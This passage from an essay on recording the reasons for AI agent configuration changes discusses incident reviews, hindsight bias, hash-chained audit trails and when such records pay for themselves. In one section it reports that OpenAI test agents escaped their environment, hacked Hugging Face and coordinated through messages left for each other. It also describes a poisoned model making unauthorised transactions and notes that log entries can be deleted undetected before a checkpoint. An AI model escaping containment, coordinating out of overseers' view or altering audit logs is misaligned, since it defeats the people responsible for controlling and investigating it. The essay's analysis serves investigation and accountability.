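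But someone has to suspect the assumption first. Participants in the maintenance experiments were given a defined task, such as adding a feature or adapting a decision to a new requirement, whereas an investigator starts with a bad outcome and perhaps dozens of recent changes, most of them harmless. The experimenters also supplied the reasons, so participants didn't have to find out whether any existed. A team with patchy records should therefore probably expect less favourable results.

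A maintainer needs the reasons behind the current system and may go wrong by trusting a superseded record. An investigator needs to know what people believed when they made the change, which may have been several versions ago, so the superseded record is the right one if it has a date and nobody has overwritten it. Dead links and forgotten context harm both, but they may harm investigators more because the relevant change is often older.

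Maintainers also tend to get quicker feedback than investigators. If a misleading record causes a programmer to break something, a test may fail the same day. An investigator who accepts a plausible but wrong reason may close the review and learn of the mistake only when the failure happens again. With a language model, even a rerun may not expose the mistake. The experiments timed people and in some cases checked their decisions, but did not test whether a recorded reason can lead someone to the wrong explanation of a failure.

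The largest difference is that maintainers mostly want to know how a system works and what will happen if someone changes it. They can often finish the job without asking why people made an earlier change and let it through. These experiments therefore barely address that question, which is the one recorded reasons did most to answer in the AI failures described earlier.

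## What can a written reason tell an incident review that logs and interviews cannot?

The most likely thing a written reason can add to logs and interviews is a record of what people expected before they knew the outcome. A written reason is only worth having if it supplies something that the logs and the person who made the change can't. If a reviewer wants to know why somebody lowered a threshold, they can usually ask them. Most review methods rely on interviews, and a half-hour conversation can bring out far more than a two-line note.

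### How a review proceeds

According to *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large online services, a postmortem should record an incident's impact, response, root causes and follow-up actions. Google's teams write one after any significant failure, such as data loss. Senior engineers then check whether the draft includes the key data and a deep enough analysis of the cause.

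In the guide *Howie* (short for "how we got here"), Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda describe an investigation led by one person, ideally someone who understands the system but took no part in the response and has no authority over the people involved. The investigator collects chat transcripts, alerts and background on who works on what, and builds a timeline. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* includes a template whose timeline has room for decisions as well as events.

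Maguire and colleagues want investigators to turn the timeline into a story that includes the confusion and false starts. The investigator notes each explanation proposed during the incident, who proposed it, and what evidence supported it or ruled it out. If an engineer wrote "I think the new model is behind this, let's roll it back", the investigator would later ask what the engineer had noticed and why a rollback seemed right.

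Interviews last between 20 minutes and an hour, and the interviewee should speak about five times as much as the interviewer. The guide's list of interviewees includes the person who wrote the change and the person who wrote the ticket asking for it. Their accounts will differ, and discussing those differences is often the most productive part of the group meeting. The investigator circulates initial findings beforehand so that nothing in the meeting comes as a surprise.

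Throughout, the investigator tries to learn why each action made sense at the time. This idea draws heavily on the work of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whose *The Field Guide to Understanding "Human Error"* Maguire and colleagues cite. Dekker argues that people do what seems reasonable to them given their goals, their knowledge and what they are paying attention to. Saying only that an engineer should have been more careful doesn't explain what the engineer did.

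Google similarly asks reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. People are sometimes careless, so this can't be true of every incident, but the assumption is mainly meant to make people willing to talk.

These methods work well for the period after somebody notices a failure, when people are messaging each other constantly. They work less well for a change made weeks earlier, which the engineer may have discussed with one colleague or nobody. A reviewer can therefore end up with a minute-by-minute account of the response but almost nothing about the decision that led to the failure.

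### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's view of the past. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff told one group no outcome and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of those four were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

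| Outcome | Average estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Average estimate by students who believed this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Believing that an outcome had occurred raised students' estimates of its probability by 15 to 23 percentage points. It also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. This second effect matters for an incident review because reviewers have to pick out the important entries from thousands of lines of logs.

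In the second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third, people who knew the outcome tried to predict the answers of others who didn't. Both groups overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on a US patient safety site, quotes Fischhoff's name for the effect, "creeping determinism".

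FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments and records two as failures. From one of these, a preregistered 2025 study, Seda and colleagues concluded that Fischhoff's original experiment has low replicability. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found hindsight bias. That experiment is the closest to an incident interview, in which people try to set aside what they now know. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect in the table.

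### What a record dated before the failure could add

A reason written down before a failure can't be influenced by hindsight about it. That such a record would improve an incident review is an inference. Fischhoff's experiments did not test whether an earlier written record would have corrected anyone's judgement, and the participants were judging events they had played no part in, whereas an engineer is remembering their own decision.

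The earlier note about the refund agent read "reviewers overloaded, tried 0.80 on 200 past refunds, no errors". If the agent pays a large refund to a fraudster six weeks after the change, the engineer may sincerely remember having felt uneasy about 0.80, and a manager may say the number was obviously too low. With the note, the incident reviewer can see that the engineer relied on a test that had found no errors.

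The note also lets a reviewer criticize the change without relying on the fraud. If the agent wrongly approved 1.5% of refunds, and the errors fell at random, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 cases without a mistake. At 10,000 refunds a month, that error rate would mean 150 wrong payments. So the test was too small to rule out an expensive problem, and anyone could have worked this out on the day of the change. The team can learn much more from this criticism than from being told only that the threshold turned out badly.

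A reviewer might learn about the 200 cases without the note, either from saved test results or from the engineer's memory, if it is accurate. The note would then add only that the team considered the test sufficient, which is still useful to know.

A written reason is more valuable when the review comes long after the change. In a follow-up chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, Google criticises a sample postmortem that came out four months after an incident, because people would have forgotten key details by then. It praises another that the team circulated within a week. But even a prompt review only records fresh memories of the failure. If an agent fails six weeks after a change, the engineer's memory of making the change is already six weeks old when the review begins.

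Someone reading a dated record can still be misled by hindsight. The reviewer already knows about the fraud, so the phrase "reviewers overloaded" may look like evidence of a team cutting corners, even though half the changes that month may have had a similar note and caused no trouble. The reviewer could also read the notes for harmless changes, or show the note to a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident and ask what they think might go wrong. Neither takes long, but both are suggestions that follow from the experiments, not established practice.

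### What interviews reach and records miss

The case for relying on interviews is strong, partly because people know a lot that they don't write down. Maguire and colleagues describe a review in which the investigator asked an engineer how they had found the source of a problem. The engineer had seen it so often that they had built a private dashboard to watch for it. When the others saw the dashboard, they began naming other parts of the software that they didn't trust and quietly watched. None of them would have put this in a change record, because they weren't changing anything.

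If an engineer says that 0.80 "seemed fine", an interviewer can also ask what would have made it seem wrong, while a reader of the note has only what was written. Maguire and colleagues also let interviewees go off the record, and the investigator can use what they say as a lead without attributing it to them. People may admit in private that they were rushing to meet a deadline, but they are less likely to write it in a permanent file.

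A bigger objection is that many failures come from combinations that nobody chose. Google's follow-up chapter describes a real outage that began when engineers were retiring a rack of servers. The automated process wiped the disks and then failed, so the engineers ran it again to find out why. By then there were no active machines left in the rack, so the software produced an empty list. Because of a bug, another part of the system took an empty list to mean "no filter", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type around the world. (Users noticed little more than a slight delay, because Google had enough spare capacity elsewhere.)

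Rerunning a failed job is a sensible way to investigate it. The written reason would have been "retrying to debug the failure", which is true but explains almost nothing about the outage. The outage depended on how one piece of software interpreted an empty list from another, and nobody had made a decision about that.

AI agents may make such failures more common. Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software reliability, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) that agents can act in ways people would never have expected, and that more capable models will be harder to reason about. If so, the written reasons will often omit the risk that caused the failure, because people couldn't have imagined it. Huerta Granda, who co-wrote the Howie guide, makes a related point in the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk, *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026):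 failures usually result from many things going right, changing and interacting unexpectedly.

Written reasons can also distort a review by drawing attention to the changes that have them. Suppose a team made twelve changes in a month and explained five. A reviewer will find it much easier to build an explanation around those five, particularly if one of the notes mentions a risk similar to what happened. The real cause may be an unexplained edit, or a model update that the provider never announced. Since public projects often leave prompt changes unexplained, most reviewers would probably have to work with patchy records.

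These objections are strong against using records instead of interviews, but much weaker against using both. A note gives the interviewer something specific to ask about. "How did you pick those 200 refunds?" is likely to get a better answer than "Why did you change the threshold?", and it may lead the engineer to mention that the sample contained no refunds above £500. Maguire and colleagues already do this with chat messages, quoting a person's words back to them and asking what they meant. A change record would let an investigator do the same for a decision made before the incident.

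Records can also help a little with interactions between decisions. In the Uber case, the reasons for the braking design and for having a single operator showed that one decision undermined the other. This only works when people stated the conflicting assumptions. In Google's outage, nobody had thought about the empty list, so a record would have contained no assumption about it.

A persuasive written reason may lead a reviewer to overlook changes that have no recorded reason. To guard against this, the reviewer can list every change in the change log before reading any of the reasons, and test those that could plausibly have caused the incident. This takes discipline, but it is ordinary investigative practice.

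### When people expect blame

A written reason is only useful if it is honest, and people have grounds to be guarded about what they write. Google warns that naming individuals in a postmortem makes engineers afraid of public shame and may lead them to cover up facts that others need. In its follow-up chapter, a hypothetical senior executive says of an outage, "Someone must have known beforehand this was a bad idea". This is how hindsight leads to blame, because once a failure seems to have been predictable, people conclude that somebody must have failed to predict it. Google suggests replying by asking whether there were any warning signs and why people might have dismissed them.

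A team can leave names out of a postmortem, but version control software normally attaches a name and a time to every change. An engineer who writes that they accepted a risk is therefore on record as having done so before they know the consequences. Writing "threshold updated following review" is safer because it doesn't commit anyone to a reason, but an investigator can't learn from it why the threshold was changed.

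In a lawsuit, the other side can often demand internal documents, and a frank note about an accepted risk could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. The note might also help the company by showing that it had considered the risk and tested for it. But an engineer can't know how a court will interpret it, and a cautious legal department may advise staff to write less.

Aviation and medicine have dealt with a similar problem by protecting some accounts of what went wrong. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the regulator will often waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. In healthcare, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain reports and analyses that hospitals prepare to learn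 from errors.

Google traces its blameless reviews to healthcare and avionics, but it offers no figures on whether protection makes people more candid. These schemes show that regulators and lawmakers thought it would, but not how much more candid people became or whether their accounts were more accurate.

The schemes are also a poor match for change records because they mostly protect what people report or conclude after something has gone wrong. The 2005 Act does not cover a patient's ordinary medical record, which doctors write during care and a court can still see. A note explaining a new threshold is much more like that record than like the later analysis. A company could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest note, which might ease fear of the boss, but it can't guarantee that a court will never read the note.

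### What outside investigators can reach

So far the reviewer has been a colleague who can open the change log and message the engineer. An outside reviewer often can't do either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the model's internal parameters and training data. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, such as logs, prompts and settings. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, so the investigator must ask for anything else.

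In one hypothetical example, a firm runs a financial adviser agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the agent begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Access | What they can establish | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | Poisoned training examples are linked to the behaviour | High |
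| Firm using the agent | Grey-box | A suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source is unclear | Low |

In this example, the regulator also learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the version that caused the harm can no longer be tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. This would let outsiders trust the change log, but it would not explain why anyone had made a change. Their long list of evidence to collect includes prompts and configuration but not the reasons behind them.

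The three levels also suit reasons less well than they suit technical evidence. The provider may know why it updated the model, but only the firm knows why it adopted the update or allowed the agent to make transactions. An investigator with access to every parameter of the model could still know nothing about the firm's decision, and would need documents or interviews from both companies to explain how the change went into use.

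Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access often combines the three levels, and that nobody has tested their framework on a set of real investigations. The largest recent inquiry into AI agents had a combination of access levels.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

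METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the evidence its three investigators had. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators could establish what instructions the agents had received, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

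This is far more than most outsiders get, but it was incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts also didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The investigators couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, according to OpenAI, for its own researchers. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

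There was so much data that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Even with the complete text, the investigators thought until their third visit that a word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name. People at OpenAI helped them understand how the datasets had been put together, which they could not have learned from the data alone.

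OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the incident, and how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained why they followed each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this.

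METR's investigation produced excellent evidence about the agents' reasons but very little about OpenAI's. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR, however, says that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked, and that, except where noted, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when making judgement calls during drafting.

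Readers have to rely on OpenAI's report for the company's decisions. The report gives reasons for the test environment's setup. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so the results would show what the models were capable of. It had given agents access to an internal store of software packages so they could install what they needed without contacting public sites directly. OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. That may well be right, but OpenAI wrote this after the break-in, and the report does not quote any document from when engineers chose the settings.

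OpenAI has published no reason for one decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a run of the same cybersecurity test and found that agents were leaving messages for one another. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report records many of the agents' actions to the minute but omits this advice, perhaps because it lists only technical events.

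The date fell within the period METR and Redwood could examine, but the advice was outside their remit because their seven questions were about agents. After further trouble in early July, OpenAI tightened the configuration and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the message board existed or how significant it was. But the staff who handled the June alert had already linked the activity to a message board.

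A sentence written on 27 June could have helped explain this. The on-call staff may have thought the activity was harmless, that the network controls would contain it, or that stopping a research run wasn't their decision. Each would point to a different weakness. OpenAI may have such a note, or may have learned the answer from interviews, since it says it is still reviewing, separately from the technical report, how it responds to such incidents. It also brought in outside lawyers and experts to help, so there may be legal reasons for saying little.

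Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it may have been. OpenAI writes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Anyone reading about the June alert now knows what happened in July, but the on-call staff did not. The report also does not include how many similar alerts had not led to an incident.

OpenAI could change its procedures without publishing the reason. When its new monitoring alerts staff to a possible problem, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to stop a run. Together, these changes may work whether staff underestimated the danger or thought they lacked permission.

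## What should a change record contain, and when is it worth writing?

A sentence from OpenAI's on-call staff about the June alert would have helped an investigator only if it was easy to find, reliably dated and clearly tied to one version of the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail intended to meet these conditions. It is a chronological log of technical events and people's decisions about them, and it makes later alterations detectable.

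### How the audit trail works

Software writes most of the entries. Small pieces of code, which Ojewale and colleagues call emitters, sit inside the tools a team already uses. The emitters add an entry whenever a training run ends, a deployment starts or someone changes a setting in the live system.

People write the other three kinds of entry. An approval authorises something, such as putting a new model into use. A risk waiver allows an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the team has finished its evaluations. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason or statement, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions, and links to supporting documents such as test reports.

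Both kinds of entry use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an investigator who searches for a deployment gets its approvals and changed settings in a single timeline.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. A complaint arrives months later. The bank can see from the audit trail which model and prompt were live, who approved them and what reasons they gave. It still has to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why that customer got that advice.

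The design asks people for a reason when they approve something, but the automatic entry for a changed setting doesn't include one, and that is where incident reviewers most need help. If the bank let engineers change a threshold without approval, the trail would show only the old and new numbers. The design lets organisations close this gap by adding rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

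Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that the design can work, but they did not test it in an investigation. They leave the question of how developers and auditors would use such a trail to future research. They also warn that the order of events doesn't prove cause. If errors rise the day after someone changes a threshold, that change is an obvious possible cause, but the model's provider may have updated something on the same day.

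### A chain of three entries

The audit trail uses hashes to reveal later edits. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of text, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. The program uses a standard method called SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so the entries form a chain. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

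Here is a chain with invented four-character codes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: refund threshold set to 0.90 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 12 May: change to 0.80 approved, 485 of 500 past cases right | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 12 May: refund threshold set to 0.80 | a94b | 03fd |

Suppose that after a failure someone changes "485" to "495" in entry 2. A reviewer who recalculates the entry's hash will get e520 instead of the stored a94b. The person could replace the stored hash with e520, but entry 3 would still list a94b as the previous hash. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every entry after it.

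*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a similar chain by editing, deleting, inserting or reordering entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every alteration. The mathematics almost guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirmed that the code worked.

Anyone who controls the storage can still quickly recalculate the whole chain. The usual remedy is to have an outsider keep a checkpoint, a short code that summarises the log up to a certain entry. *CATP* (2026) tested this on a log of 600 entries with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400. When the researchers cut the log to 350 entries, it passed its own check, but an auditor holding the second checkpoint could detect the loss. When they cut it to 550, nothing revealed the missing entries. Someone can therefore delete the newest entries undetected if they do it before the next checkpoint.

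A chain also can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing an agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In one invented case, the log shows that a user confirmed an email in a chat window, but the company's authorisation server has no matching approval. This disproves the company's claim that a person properly approves every such email. Zhao notes that even a full set of records would not show what the approver had understood.

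*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a comparison of this kind for system prompts. A registry stores the hash of each approved prompt, and software compares it with the prompt the agent is using. If they differ, the software suspends the agent. The check could have caught the unauthorised edit to Grok, though it would not have explained it.

Most incident reviewers have little reason to suspect forgery, so a hash chain is mainly useful to them as evidence that someone wrote the reason before the failure. Teams that use Git already have much of this benefit, because Git also links each commit to the previous one by a hash. A chain does not show whether the recorded reason is true.

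### A record for the refund threshold

The refund agent can show what a useful record might contain. All the figures in this example are invented.

In May the agent runs on model A and sends a human any decision with a confidence score below 0.90. The reviewers have fallen behind. Of the 10,000 requests in April, 500 scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the reviewers agreed with the agent on 485 of them (97%). The team lowers the threshold to 0.80, which will spare the reviewers about 500 cases a month. An engineer writes this record:

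> **Refund threshold: 0.90 to 0.80**  
> **Date and people:** 12 May. The refunds engineer proposed the change and the head of operations approved it.  
> **Running with:** Model A, prompt version 31.  
> **Aim:** Clear the review backlog by sending reviewers about 500 fewer cases a month.  
> **Evidence:** April had 500 cases that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and reviewers agreed with the agent on 485 of them. The saved results are attached.  
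> **Assumption:** Decisions in this range are about 97% right. We have checked this only for model A.  
> **Accepted risk:** About 15 wrong decisions a month that a reviewer would have caught.  
> **Recheck:** Before any change of model.  
> **To undo:** Set the threshold back to 0.90.

In September the team switches to model B, which did better in general tests, and nobody looks at the May record. Of the next 10,000 requests, 900 score between 0.80 and 0.90, and only 810 of those decisions are right. Wrong decisions in this range have risen from 15 to 90.

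Two effects multiply to produce this sixfold rise. Model B puts 1.8 times as many cases in the range, and its error rate there is 10% instead of 3%. The extra cases alone would have produced 27 errors, and the higher error rate alone would have produced 50.

The team doesn't notice straight away because cases in this range no longer go to a reviewer, so it has stopped collecting the information that had justified lowering the threshold. It learns of the errors only when the finance department queries some refunds, and staff then have to check the 900 cases by hand.

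An incident reviewer would naturally suspect the change of model. Going back to model A would reduce the errors, which would seem to confirm that model B was worse. But the record contains an assumption that the team checked only for model A. That points to a different remedy, which is to keep model B and reset the threshold. The reviewer can test this by splitting the 900 cases:

| Model B's score | Cases | Right | Wrong |
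|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 500 | 425 | 75 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 400 | 385 | 15 |

A threshold of 0.85 would bring the errors back to 15 a month and still spare the reviewers 400 cases. That is acceptable if the team agreed in May to a limit of 15 wrong decisions a month, but not if it agreed to at least 97% accuracy, because only 96.25% of the 400 decisions would be right. The engineer recorded the risk as a number of wrong decisions, which suggests that 0.85 would be acceptable, but it would be worth asking.

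A good engineer could have found the answer without the record by checking how accurate model B was at each score. The record makes that check an obvious one to try. If a prompt edit had caused the errors instead, the same assumption could have wasted the reviewer's time.

The record would have been most useful in September, before the switch, if someone had seen the instruction to recheck. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes software that links the parts of a configuration, so that changing one flags the others that depend on it. If the team had linked the threshold to model A, replacing the model would have flagged the threshold. Quessadda-Vial has built a working version and tried it on sample configurations, but someone still has to enter any link the software can't work out.

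Real models also need different thresholds. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. One model needed a threshold of 0.205 to limit hints to 2% of the moments that didn't need one, while another needed 0.725. The task is very different from approving refunds, but a team that swapped one of these models for another and kept the old threshold would have the same problem.

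Confidence scores can also be misleading when they are very high. In one group of answers examined in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a model gave 184 answers a confidence of at least 0.99, but only 82.1% of them were correct. A team can't rely on confidence to show which cases a new model will get wrong, either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the best warning sign varied with the task and the update. The safest course is to rerun past cases on the new model, which is easier if the change record links to them.

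### When does a record save staff time?

A change record costs time whenever someone writes one but saves time only if a later investigation needs it. On average, a record pays for itself in staff time when

**c < p × f × h**

where

- c is the time it takes to write the record
- p is the chance that someone will later investigate the change
- f is the chance that the investigator finds the record and it helps
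- h is the number of hours it then saves, compared with asking colleagues and reading logs

Out of N changes, investigators look into p × N, and records help with f × p × N, saving h hours each time. The total saving is N × p × f × h hours, and writing all the records takes N × c hours. Dividing both totals by N gives the averages per change that the rule compares.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and each record takes five minutes to write. Investigators later look into 2% of the changes, a record helps in 40% of those cases, and it saves six hours when it does. The average record is then worth 0.02 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.048 hours, or just under three minutes, which is less than it costs. But if the team can guess which changes are risky, it can do much better:

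| Records written | Cost | Investigated changes covered | Time saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 83 hours | 20 | 48 hours | Loses 35 hours |
| Riskiest 200 | 17 hours | 15 | 36 hours | Gains 19 hours |
| Other 800 | 67 hours | 5 | 12 hours | Loses 55 hours |

With these figures, a five-minute record is worth writing if the chance of an investigation is above about 3.5%. For the other 800 changes the chance is about 0.6%, so a record is worth only 54 seconds of work, which is long enough to write a sentence.

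No known study has measured these quantities for AI agents, but figures from ordinary software show how much the result can vary. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of the code changes that go live at Amazon's streaming service lead to a formally reviewed incident. If our invented team had the same rate, the average record would be worth about seven minutes, and the team should write all 1,000 records.

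Recording reasons could also take much longer than five minutes. *Incrementally Introducing Process Model Rationale Support in an Organization* (2013) estimates from its authors' experience that collecting and using reasons normally adds 15% to 20% to the planned effort, or 18 to 24 minutes for a two-hour change. The estimate covers a fuller process than writing a short record, and it concerns descriptions of how organisations develop software, but a team that asks for a long form should expect to spend more time on it.

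### Can a team tell which changes are risky?

Writing only 200 records makes sense only if the team knows which 200 changes to choose. Meta uses software to rank code changes by risk. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), the riskiest 10% of changes accounted for 27.9% of severe incidents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, with Meta's risk score able to catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes.

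If the invented team recorded only its riskiest 100 changes, this would take about eight hours. The records would save about 13 hours if the ranking were as good as the one from 2024, and about 29 hours if it caught 60%. So even a mediocre ranking could make records worthwhile, provided investigations follow the same pattern as incidents.

Software that ranks code changes by risk may be bad at ranking changes to an agent's configuration. Kurup and colleagues found that the complexity and structure of the code predicted risk well, while the number of lines changed was a weak predictor. Changing a setting from 0.90 to 0.80 doesn't affect the code's structure, so a similar tool would probably rate it as safe.

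A team therefore needs its own rule for which changes to prompts, models and thresholds to record. One simple rule is to ask whether the change lets the agent do more without a human checking, and how long a mistake could go unnoticed. Lowering the refund threshold looks risky on both counts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only staff time, but the harm a record prevents may matter far more. Model B made 75 more wrong decisions a month than the team had accepted. If each cost £60, the company would lose £4,500 a month, or about £150 a day. Five minutes spent writing a record that helped the team fix the threshold two days sooner would save £300. For an agent that can delete data or give medical advice, staff time might be negligible compared with the harm.

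The average also doesn't show how much investigations vary in difficulty. Most records would save no time, but Anthropic took more than a week to find the caching bug in Claude Code. In the example of 1,000 records, one record that saved an extra 36 hours in a hard case would turn the loss into a small gain, though a team can't know beforehand which record that will be.

Even without an investigation, a record can help the next person who changes the threshold, and writing one can expose a gap in the plan, as it sometimes did for the IBM team.

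However, a misleading record can waste an investigator's time. If g is the chance of this and m is the hours lost, the value of a record falls to p × (f × h − g × m). With g at 0.1 and m at six hours, the average record in the example is worth about two minutes instead of three. The formula also leaves out the legal risk of writing down a known danger, and the time investigators spend reading records that turn out to be irrelevant.

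Because of these gaps, a team can't use the formula to calculate exactly how many records to write. It is better for comparing options, and it shows that shortening records, making them easier to find and choosing the right changes to record can each matter as much as writing more records.

### Which fields matter most?

Software can fill in the old and new values, the time, who made the change, and the model and prompt versions in use. People should use their five minutes to write down what software can't capture.

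| What to write | How it helps an incident reviewer |
|---|---|
| What the change should do, stated exactly | Distinguishes a mistake from a deliberate choice |
| What the team is assuming, and for which model or data | Gives the reviewer something specific to test |
| What the team checked, with the sample size and saved results | Shows whether the check was good enough |
| What risk the team accepted, and any doubts people raised | Explains why people let the change through |
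| When to recheck or reverse it | Shows whether a temporary or conditional decision has expired |

The assumption should have its own field, because people tend to leave it out. Nygard's decision record has no heading for it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents in lending, says that reviewers of a change expect a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. A record of the refund threshold could include all four without mentioning that the team had tested only model A.

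A change record that reports a result should also give the figure from before the change. Meta's system lets some low-risk code changes go live without human review, and the company relaxed its cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that the system's approval rate reached 60.31% afterwards, but they don't give the earlier rate beside it, so a reader can't tell how much difference the new cut-off made. Adding the old figure takes seconds when the change is made, but recovering it a year later may be impossible.

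Rejected alternatives are a lower priority for an incident review unless someone argued strongly for one of them. They may matter more to a person redesigning the system, since Falessi and colleagues found that the value of each kind of information depends on the reader's task.

If there is time to write only one sentence, it should give the aim of the change and the assumption behind it. "Lowered to 0.80 to clear the backlog, assuming model A stays 97% right in this range" takes less than a minute to write. It would have pointed the reviewer to the faulty threshold almost as well as the full record.

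### Which changes should come first?

Changes that remove a human check or give an agent new powers should have a full record, because mistakes can spread before anyone sees them. A change of model should have one too, because prompts and thresholds that suited the old model may not suit the new one. That record should list which settings the team retested and which it did not.

Removals are easy to overlook when recording changes. Before deleting an old rule from a prompt, an engineer should write down why they think deleting it is safe, because they may be wrong, as Anthropic was when it removed its sampling workaround.

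A change shouldn't be exempt just because it is small. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which applies to financial firms, warns that changes of any scale carry risks. But correcting a spelling mistake in a message to staff rarely needs more than the automatic entry, and demanding a full record for it will probably make a team's other records worse.

Emergency changes are the hardest case. Someone lowers a limit or rewrites a prompt in a hurry, often without the usual tests, so a later investigation is likely. But emergencies are also when delay does the most harm. If an agent is paying out duplicate refunds, taking five minutes to write a record first can mean five more minutes of duplicate payments.

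The sensible compromise is to write one line immediately and the rest later. The line might read "Duplicate refunds, cause unknown, sending everything to reviewers until Friday". The EU regulation similarly requires firms to have procedures to document, reassess and approve emergency changes after making them (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024).

The engineer should date the fuller explanation separately and leave the original line unchanged, because hindsight may influence what is added later. The deadline matters because once the refunds look normal again, nobody has an urgent reason to remove a temporary fix. Ojewale and colleagues' risk waiver suits this situation, since it can allow an exception for a fixed period. If the exception is still in force a month later, an investigator can see that the team meant it to be temporary.

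## Can AI systems write or recover the reasons for changes?

Five minutes is too long to spend recording the reason for most routine changes, but an AI system can draft a note in seconds. AI agents also make many of the changes now, and leading AI laboratories leave much of their coding to them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,226 established GitHub projects to which agents had already contributed. About 6% of the commits between June 2025 and August 2026 carried an agent's signature. The true share is probably higher, because users can switch the signatures off.

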